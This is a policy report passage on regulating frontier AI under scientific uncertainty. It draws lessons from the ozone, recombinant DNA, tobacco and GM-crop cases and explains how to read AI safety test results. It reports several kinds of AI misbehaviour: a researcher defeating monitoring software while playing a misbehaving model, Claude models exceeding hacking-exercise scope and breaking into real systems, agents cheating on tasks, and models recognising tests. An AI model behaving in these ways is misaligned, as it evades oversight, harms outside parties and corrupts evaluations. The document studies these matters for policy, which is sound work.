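When an AI model's test results are inconclusive, a regulator could permit limited sales instead of choosing between full release and a ban. Accelerated approval similarly lets patients have a drug while the company finishes proving that it works. A regulator could, for example, let a developer sell the model to screened customers for six months, with extra safeguards, while trials continue. To avoid repeating the Makena case, the permission should end automatically if the developer misses the deadline, so that the regulator doesn't have to win a legal fight to withdraw it.

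The burden of proof can also be split. The government could first have to show that a model belongs to a class with specific dangerous abilities, such as giving expert-level help with growing viruses. That is far easier than proving that a catastrophe is imminent, and most developers would not have to prove anything. The developer of a model in that class would then have to show that its safeguards work. The model could go on sale if the government's evidence was too weak. If the government made its case but the developer did not, the model would stay restricted until there was better evidence.

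## Lessons from decisions made before the science was settled

Governments have often had to decide whether to act while scientists still disagreed about a danger. The dangers from ozone-destroying chemicals and cigarettes proved real, while fears about gene-splicing experiments and genetically modified food proved mostly unfounded. A reasonable decision can still turn out badly, so judging each case fairly requires considering what people knew when they decided.

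### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in a chain reaction. The prediction came from laboratory chemistry and computer models, and nobody had yet measured any ozone loss.

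At first, American officials waited. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the controversy, the Consumer Product Safety Commission declined to act in July 1975, a month after Oregon banned CFC sprays, because it thought the evidence insufficient. A federal task force referred the question to the National Academy of Sciences and said that if the Academy confirmed the danger, agencies should start writing restrictions, which could take effect by January 1978.

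The Academy's committee reported in September 1976. Its best estimate was that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range of 2% to 20%. Resources' *aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a contemporary article, explains why nobody could check the estimate directly. Past emissions should already have destroyed about 0.5% of the ozone, but natural fluctuations of up to 5% either way were enough to hide such a small loss. The committee thought some regulation was almost certain to be necessary. It also calculated that waiting two more years would destroy at most another sixth of a percentage point of the ozone and cause perhaps fewer than five deaths a year a century later.

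Federal agencies announced a phase-out within a month anyway, though writing the rule took up the two years. They proposed it in May 1977, issued it in March 1978 and made companies stop producing CFCs for most sprays that October. The ban was cheap. According to a CPSC announcement, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the aerosol industry might lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, while consumers might save $58 million to $240 million a year because other sprays cost less. Companies could switch to other propellants or simple pumps, and the agencies exempted essential products such as asthma inhalers. The ban did not cover refrigerators and air conditioners, where CFCs were harder to replace.

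The case for going further then seemed to weaken. The Academy raised its estimate of the eventual loss to 16.5% in 1979 but had cut it to between 2% and 4% by 1984. In May 1985, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than 30%. None of the models had predicted this "ozone hole", because they left out chemical reactions that take place on thin clouds in the extreme cold of polar winter. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low readings, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

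The 1976 committee carefully calculated the harm from waiting, but its model was incomplete. Its range of 2% to 20% reflected known uncertainties in the chemistry and could not account for reactions that nobody had thought of. The agencies that acted early did not know about those reactions either. They were right to act mainly because the measure was cheap enough to be worthwhile on the Academy's own estimates.

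On 16 September 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production of the main CFCs by 1998. Many scientists suspected that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but other theories survived. That day, according to NASA, a research aircraft over Antarctica collected the "smoking gun" data, which showed ozone falling as a chlorine compound increased. *Discovering the Cause of the Ozone Hole*, from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, describes governments as acting after research had explained the hole. The accounts differ partly because Susan Solomon, a NOAA scientist, had proposed the correct explanation in 1986, but the data that ruled out the alternatives came too late for the negotiators.

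Governments could start with a modest cut because they had also agreed to review it. Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* required them to assess the controls at least every four years from 1990. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the results. In June 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in November 1992 they brought the deadline forward to January 1996. Poorer countries had longer to comply.

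In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they harmed people's health by depleting ozone. It did not say what evidence would be enough. When three US senators reminded the company of its promise in early March 1988, it refused to stop. Later that month a scientific panel reported that ozone had declined over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and DuPont announced that it would end production.

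The treaty has worked. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), gives 2040 as the expected date for ozone to return to its 1980 level over most of the world, and about 2066 for Antarctica. Scientists need long records to confirm the trend because weather changes the hole from year to year. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, but NOAA (2026) reports that weather caused a greater loss in 2026. The WMO now warns that scientists are losing the ability to track the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

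### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. They acknowledged that they were judging potential risks and had few data. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

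About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and ruled out a few experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, issued strict guidelines along these lines and made them a condition of its grants. The guidelines required the most secure laboratories to have airlocks and showers.

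The danger soon looked much smaller. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to be too weak to establish itself in the human gut. NIH researchers also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

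The guidelines did hold up research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the human insulin gene into bacteria, which required the highest level of security. The team flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, spent weeks working under its rules, and found that it had copied a rat gene from a contaminated sample. That same year Genentech, a new company, got bacteria to make human insulin using synthetic DNA, which faced lighter rules. Patients could buy it from 1982, so they probably lost little time. James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

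The burden stayed small largely because the NIH could change its own grant conditions. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had written the 1976 precautions into law, the NIH could not have relaxed them without new legislation. This supports the worry about lock-in and shows that putting early precautions in rules an agency can revise itself reduces the risk.

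However, Asilomar had a narrow agenda. The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and concentrated on accidents in laboratories whose staff wanted to be safe. An AI conference with the same focus would not address the risk from people who intend to use a model for an attack.

### Tobacco

The evidence against cigarettes became strong long before governments did much about them. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients in London hospitals with patients who had other illnesses. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, while 27 of the 649 other men were. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results from the United States the same year.

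Studies of this kind could not rule out the possibility that something else caused both smoking and cancer. Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician and a consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that a gene might do so. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if smokers got lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers and a gene explained the whole difference, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a gene. Researchers had also followed large groups of people over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state commissioned after the SB 1047 veto, cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study in which smokers had a 52% higher death rate.

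The tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote in an internal document. The companies benefited for as long as the question seemed open, so they did not have to persuade anyone that smoking was safe. Casper and colleagues describe similar campaigns over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

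In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies had been allowed to veto members of the committee that wrote it, which made the conclusion hard to dismiss as biased. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones, and the federal law stopped states from adding their own health warnings to packets. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and the share did not fall below 12% until the 2020s.

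Tobacco gives little guidance on how much evidence a government needs, because by 1964 the case against smoking would have met almost any standard and the response was still only a label. It is more useful as a reason not to leave the evidence with the companies that sell the product. Lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to release many of their documents, and the largest companies settled with the states in 1998. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues draw a similar lesson but say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

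### Genetically modified crops

The European Union approved several genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s but none between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 five member states said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. Critics feared that new genes might cause allergies, spread to wild plants or harm insects. People had little trust in official reassurances because the British government had said for years that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, then had to admit in 1996 that the beef had probably killed people.

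In 1999, researchers at Cornell University reported that many monarch butterfly caterpillars died after eating leaves dusted with pollen from a type of GM maize. Two years later, field studies found that caterpillars rarely came into contact with enough of this pollen to harm them. The laboratory result was correct, but it measured what the pollen could do at a high dose and gave little information about what would happen around a farm. An AI test can have the same weakness if it shows that a model has a dangerous ability without showing how often people could use it.

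The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires countries to base their rules on a scientific assessment of the risk. When the evidence is insufficient for such an assessment, Article 5.7 lets a country adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but the country must look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan lost a case in 1999 over its tests on imported fruit, partly because it had not sought the missing information or reviewed its rule for almost four years.

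The WTO panel ruled against the EU in 2006. It found that the freeze had breached WTO rules by causing "undue delay" in the approval process. Six member states had also banned GM products that the EU had already approved. The panel rejected the Article 5.7 defence of these bans because the EU's scientific committees had assessed the products, which showed that there was enough evidence to do so. The panel did not rule on whether GM food was safe.

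Later research mostly favoured the crops. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed more than 900 publications and found no convincing evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that weeds resistant to weedkillers had become a major farming problem. European caution also did harm outside Europe. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage in 2002, partly because of health worries and partly because it feared losing farm exports to Europe.

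Better studies might not have ended the European dispute over GM crops, because some opponents had wanted all along to protect small farms or limit the power of seed companies. Since 2015 the EU has let member states ban the growing of an approved GM crop for reasons such as farming policy or land use, without having to claim that it is dangerous. When people object to a technology for reasons like these, asking them for evidence of harm encourages them to argue about safety instead.

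### How common false alarms are

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case studies about early warnings, nearly all of them about missed dangers. For the first, its editors asked industry representatives for cases where precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second collection, Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases more systematically. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms.

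One study of 88 alleged false alarms found that only four were genuine. A case qualified only if a government had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the danger did not exist. That evidence came from reviews by international bodies where possible, then from national reviews, then from individual studies.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
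|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| No government acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 |
| The precaution would reduce one danger but create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The American response to swine flu in 1976 was the most costly of the four. A new flu virus infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but officials feared that distributing it would then take too long. The government stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, and the pandemic never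 came. The programme cost more than $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost a similar amount.

The other three genuine false alarms were a US warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and extra maize planting in 1971 to offset a crop disease that did much less damage than officials had expected. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

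Their figures do not support such a firm conclusion. Of the 32 cases in which they thought the answer was clear, they judged 28 to be real dangers and four, or one in eight, to be false alarms. If all 32 unclear cases also turned out to be regulated and harmless, the share would rise to 36 out of 64, or 56%. Neither figure is a rate for regulation in general, because the cases came mostly from books and articles by people who already thought there was too much regulation.

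The verdicts are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticises the original version of the study for calling many dangers real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says, for example, that it counted deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their table lists the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real danger, although food regulators generally consider it safe in normal amounts.

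The definition also excludes some harmful scares. A small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Larger studies found no link, but the case does not count as a false alarm because no government withdrew the vaccine. The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 are not among the 88 cases, although they probably meet the definition.

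The four false alarms also cannot be compared with a count of missed dangers, because nobody compiled the missed dangers in the same way. The European Environment Agency chose its case studies as examples of late action, and it acknowledges that most authors in its first collection had taken part in the events they described. For instance, Joe Farman, one of the scientists who reported the ozone hole, wrote the ozone chapter. The study of false alarms still shows that many complaints of overregulation are poorly supported, so a government should check a list of past false alarms before relying on it.

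### How far the comparisons with AI hold

| | Speed of change | Producers | Measuring harm | Substitutes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | The chemicals stayed the same | A small number of chemical companies | Instruments could measure ozone, but small losses were hard to see | Good for sprays, slower to develop for refrigerators | The gases last for decades |
| Recombinant DNA | Methods improved, but the standard bacterium stayed weak | Mostly publicly funded laboratories at first | Animal tests were possible | Weakened bacteria | Laboratories could destroy their samples |
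| Cigarettes | Slow | A few large companies | Deaths were countable, but decades late | None that suited most smokers | Quitting helps, but addiction makes it hard |
| GM crops | New varieties took years | A few large seed companies | Feeding and field trials were possible | Conventional seed | Farmers can stop planting, but genes may spread |
| Frontier AI | Large improvements within months | A few leaders, with others close behind | Some abilities are testable, but catastrophes are not | Older or restricted models for some uses | Companies can withdraw a model, unless they have published its weights |

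The biggest difference between CFCs and AI is the speed of change. In 1976, waiting two years meant losing at most a sixth of a percentage point of ozone, and CFC molecules would still behave the same way afterward. Leading AI models can improve many times over in two years, so a committee that advised waiting for better measurements of AI would have to explain why those measurements would still apply by the time it got them.

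This also limits the lessons from relaxing the recombinant DNA guidelines. The NIH could relax them safely because researchers went on using the same feeble bacterium. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so even if a regulator dropped its precautions for an older model after years of harmless use, it would still need them for new ones.

Ozone was also easier to measure. MIT scientists led by Susan Solomon calculated that with today's instruments, scientists could have detected the first loss of ozone in 1957, about 30 years before the discovery of the hole. AI has no single quantity like ozone whose decline would warn of a catastrophe. Better tests can detect dangerous abilities early, but a terrorist attack may happen without a gradual trend leading up to it.

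A voluntary pause would be harder to organise for AI than it was in 1974. Berg and his colleagues asked a small group of scientists who knew one another, depended largely on public money and would lose little by waiting. AI developers have investors and commercial rivals in several countries, and each would worry that the others were carrying on. The Montreal Protocol is a better model in this respect, since it bound competing companies and countries. But a similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce, because customs officers could inspect shipments of CFCs but can't inspect model weights copied over the internet.

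Substitutes for CFCs made early action on ozone cheap, and regulators can look for similar substitutes in AI. A biology student rarely needs a model that can plan work with dangerous viruses, so a company could keep that ability for approved laboratories and give everyone else a restricted version. This would be like banning CFCs in deodorant while allowing them in asthma inhalers. A good substitute may not exist when the people who need an ability could also do harm with it, as with finding security flaws in software.

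The advice to store the swine flu vaccine also applies to AI. A government can prepare for a danger without taking the step it cannot undo. It could train officials, agree on tests and pass a law allowing it to restrict a model, but use that power only if a test result justified it. Storing the vaccine would have been a poor choice if the pandemic had arrived quickly, and preparing for AI in this way has the same weakness if officials need months to act.

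Article 5.7 does not cover AI, but a legislature could copy its conditions into an AI law. Under that law, a regulator without a reliable test for biological risk could provisionally require extra safeguards, as long as it paid for research on a test and reviewed the safeguards by a fixed date. Once the test existed, the regulator would have to use it. If the results were reassuring, it could not keep the safeguards simply because some experts remained worried. The European freeze on GM crops had no deadline for a decision and lasted more than five years.

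## Judging what an AI safety test shows

A regulator who has to act on a test result needs to know how much it proves. People often treat a high score as proof of a broad ability, and a failure to find danger as proof of safety. Asking a few questions about what the testers did and doing some simple arithmetic can help regulators avoid both mistakes.

### From a score to a claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, suggests asking exactly what someone is claiming about an AI system, what the test measured, and whether the two match. Its main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs get only 65% of them right.

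A score of 90% on GPQA mostly supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives less support to the claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, because the test has no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. The score gives hardly any support to the claim that the model reasons like a graduate scientist, although some developers have drawn that conclusion from it.

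The guide lists five ways a test can fail to support a claim, and a virology exam can illustrate all of them. Suppose a model outscores virologists on written questions about growing viruses, and a minister concludes that the model would help a terrorist make a virus.

- **Content:** the exam may leave out essential parts of the job, such as physical skill at the laboratory bench.
- **Criterion:** nobody may have checked whether people who do well in the exam also do well in a laboratory.
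- **Construct:** the model may have chosen the right options by elimination, without knowing how to do the work.
- **External:** the virologists who wrote the questions described each problem precisely, which a novice could not do.
- **Consequences:** if the minister restricts every model that passes, biology students may lose a good tutor without any terrorist being worse off.

Salaudeen and colleagues mostly worry about companies that exaggerate what their models can do. Safety claims need to be checked for the opposite error, understating what a model can do, because a model that fails the virology exam may still be dangerous in ways the exam didn't cover. The guide recommends that developers state which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses a system in a critical field such as healthcare. A regulator could easily ask developers to do the same for safety tests.

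### What each kind of evidence can support

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Testers can run one on a new model within hours and compare its score with those of older models. Easy benchmarks for dangerous abilities provide much stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes, since a model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to teach anyone to grow one.

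Benchmarks meant to measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people, are less reliable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behavior or only its benchmark scores. METR, where Cotra works, published a wide-ranging assessment of four AI companies' internal models in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the assessors put little weight on such benchmarks.

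In *expert probing*, specialists try to make a model do something harmful or to defeat the safeguards around it. For the same assessment, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also had access to the researcher's notes, and today's models do their hardest reasoning in writing. METR therefore concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. A single success by experts proves that a safeguard can fail. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill and the time they had.

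Trials with novices come closest to measuring marginal risk, because they compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. The trials are expensive and usually need a harmless substitute for the dangerous task.

Incident data record what models or their users have done outside a planned test. They show that something can happen in practice, but they rarely give a rate that applies elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. In a separate review of hacking tests, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to real systems, or one in 47,000.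 The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 10,000 because the models, tasks and opportunities to do harm were different, so neither can be used as a general rate of misbehaviour for Claude.

Incident data also depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth break-in. Anthropic found that set only while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial filter had flagged. The wider search found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring to the extent that the filter and Claude would have detected another case.

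| Evidence | Time needed | What it supports best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Hours or days | The model can or can't do these tasks | The tasks may differ from the real danger |
| Expert probing | Days or weeks | A particular failure is possible | Finding nothing may reflect too little skill or time |
| Novice trial | Months | The model helps this kind of person with this task | Small samples, and the model may be out of date |
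| Incident data | After something has gone wrong | The failure happens in practice | Unnoticed cases, and no general rate |

### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest novice trials so far. In the summer of 2025, researchers led by the organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

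Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

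The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Because so few participants finished, the results are compatible with anything from a fall in the completion rate of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, which would have doubled the rate. The researchers would have needed roughly 640 participants, four times as many as they had, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling.

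The result is also specific to the people and models tested. The participants were ordinary volunteers, and a terrorist group might persist for longer or include someone with training. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, developers had released better models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October statement in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He gave no figures there, so readers cannot compare those results with the Active Site trial.

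### What "could not rule out" meant in 2025

Tests for a dangerous ability can show that a model has it, show that it doesn't, or leave the question open. When Bengio and colleagues write that testing in 2025 "could not rule out" that models might give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, they mean that the tests left the question open.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025. The company said it had not established that the model was capable enough for its policy to require them, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

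Earlier models were easy to judge safe because they did badly even on written tests. Once models did well on those tests, developers could no longer show safety this easily, but nobody yet had good evidence of danger. In a small trial by Anthropic, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. That is a large improvement in written plans, but the Active Site trial, which used models from about the same period, found a much smaller benefit in the laboratory.

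The laboratory result does not prove that the safeguards were a mistake, because the burden they imposed was fairly small and the companies could relax them later. But filters that block dangerous questions sometimes block legitimate biologists too.

The phrase "could not rule out" can be misused in both directions. Reporting such a result as "tests found the models could help build bioweapons" claims too much, and so does reporting it as no evidence of danger. The phrase can also become a permanent excuse for caution, because a weak test never rules anything out. People who rely on it should say what test result would satisfy them, and so should people who ask for more evidence of danger.

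### How far a negative result should reassure anyone

When a test finds no dangerous ability in a model, the chance that the model has one anyway depends on how likely that was before the test and how often the test detects the ability when it is there. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and the test detects that ability 60% of the time when it is there and never gives a false positive. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%.

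Out of 100 such models, 20 would have the ability. The test would find 12 of them and miss eight. It would also correctly find nothing in the other 80, so 88 models would test negative. Eight of those would be dangerous, so the chance that a model that tests negative is dangerous is 8/88, or about 9%. If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, it would miss only one dangerous model, and the chance would be 1/81, or about 1%.

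In general, if the prior probability is *p* and the detection rate is *d*, the probability left after a negative result is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Prior probability | Left if the test detects 20% | Left if it detects 60% | Left if it detects 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 5% |

Passing a test that detects only a fifth of dangerous models changes the estimated chance of danger very little, even though a press release could truthfully say the model passed. The table also shows why two reasonable people can read the same result differently. After a model passes the test that detects 60% of dangerous models, someone who first put the chance of danger at 2% has almost stopped worrying, while someone who started at 50% still thinks it is above one in four.

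Running the test again helps only if the second run could catch what the first one missed. The 9% would fall to about 4% if the two runs were independent, but it wouldn't change if both missed the ability because the testers didn't know how to bring it out.

Developers seldom publish *d*, and it is hard to estimate. One method is to plant a problem and see whether testers find it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its training data and internal workings. The observed detection rate was 75%, but with only four teams the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A problem that arises by accident may also be harder to find than a planted one. Even so, a rough estimate from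 an exercise like this is much more useful than a report that says only that testers found nothing.

### Counting clean tests

Some safety claims are about how often a model fails, such as how often it answers a dangerous request it should refuse. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* tests with no failures, statisticians use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. They call this the *rule of three*.

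A run of 300 tests without a failure supports the claim that the model's failure rate is below 1%, but no stronger claim. A model within that limit could still answer up to 10,000 out of a million dangerous requests. Someone with an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

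The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The target for airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, proving that software meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running day and night. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular idea of having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions outvote any that failed. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs, and measuring how often they do would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

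AI developers can run tests much faster than aircraft makers can, and they may be able to afford to ask a chatbot three million automated questions. But the rule of three applies only when the tests are independent and resemble real use, and AI tests often meet neither condition.

- **Tests overlap.** If a developer writes 30 dangerous requests and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 tests but perhaps only 30 independent ones. The upper limit is then nearer 10% than 1%.
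- **Users differ from testers.** An aircraft's software receives whatever the weather and the pilot produce. A chatbot also receives requests from people who are searching for the ones that make it fail, and they share what they find.
- **Markers make mistakes.** If the person or program marking the answers notices only half the failures, 300 clean tests support only "below 2%".
- **The system changes.** A new version of the model, or a new tool connected to it, may fail in different ways, so the developer can't simply add the old clean tests to the new ones.

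A clean test record is still useful because it can show that a model rarely gives dangerous answers to ordinary requests, which protects people who come across a danger by accident. A better measure of protection against deliberate attackers is how long skilled people took to defeat the safeguards and how many failed.

### Why tests miss abilities

Testers often get less out of a model than later users do. They may have only a few days with it before release, give it poor instructions or not connect it to the right tools. A low score then reflects the testers' effort as much as the model's limits. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examined techniques for improving finished models, such as better prompting and access to tools. Most of these techniques improved performance on the relevant tasks by at least as much as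 a fivefold increase in training compute would have.

The same research explains why a test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If people discover a better technique six months after release, a model that failed a dangerous-capability test might now pass it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retest it and add safeguards, but a company that has published the weights can only warn people.

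Test questions may also leak into the text that developers use to train their models. In 2024, researchers at the company Scale AI wrote new questions in the style of a popular school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, though the leading models showed little sign of memorising the old ones. Memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is if the test measures good behaviour.

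METR found that agents had broken the test or otherwise cheated in some runs that looked like successes on long tasks. If nobody reads the transcripts, the cheating inflates the agents' measured ability and the bad behaviour goes unnoticed.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In the arithmetic of negative results, this lowers *d* by an unknown amount. The rule of three also no longer holds, because even a very large number of clean tests may reveal little about how the model behaves when it thinks it is not being tested.

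### Measuring the newest models

If a model passes every part of a test, the test cannot show how much more the model can do. In June 2026, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model failed some of them and sometimes misread detailed instructions, but it did well enough that METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. That judgment relied partly on the past trend and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so it was less independent than a test result would have been.

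The same problem had already affected METR's time horizons. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at the pace since 2023. The measurement therefore could not distinguish a model well behind the trend from one well ahead of it.

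Statistical choices also make test results less certain. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for errors in the human completion times might reduce the 50% time horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. The same correction might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. An official comparing two models should therefore check that both figures use the same success rate and method.

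Harder tests are expensive to make. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of work, more than a year and a half full-time for one person, to time two skilled people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks. By the time the tasks were ready, a new generation of models might be able to do most of them.

METR's November 2026 update also tried to measure judgment. Kinniment and colleagues' title describes abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Judgment is hard to measure because people have to decide whether a research idea is any good, and they may disagree.

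Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". METR also found that none of the designs was useful. Both findings can be true if the bar is for competent work and a useful evaluation has to be better than that. Quoting only the rating would make progress sound faster than quoting only the other finding. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish.

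A regulator knows least about abilities such as judging which research direction will succeed, and that ability matters a great deal for how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

### When the risk is low but the evidence is weak

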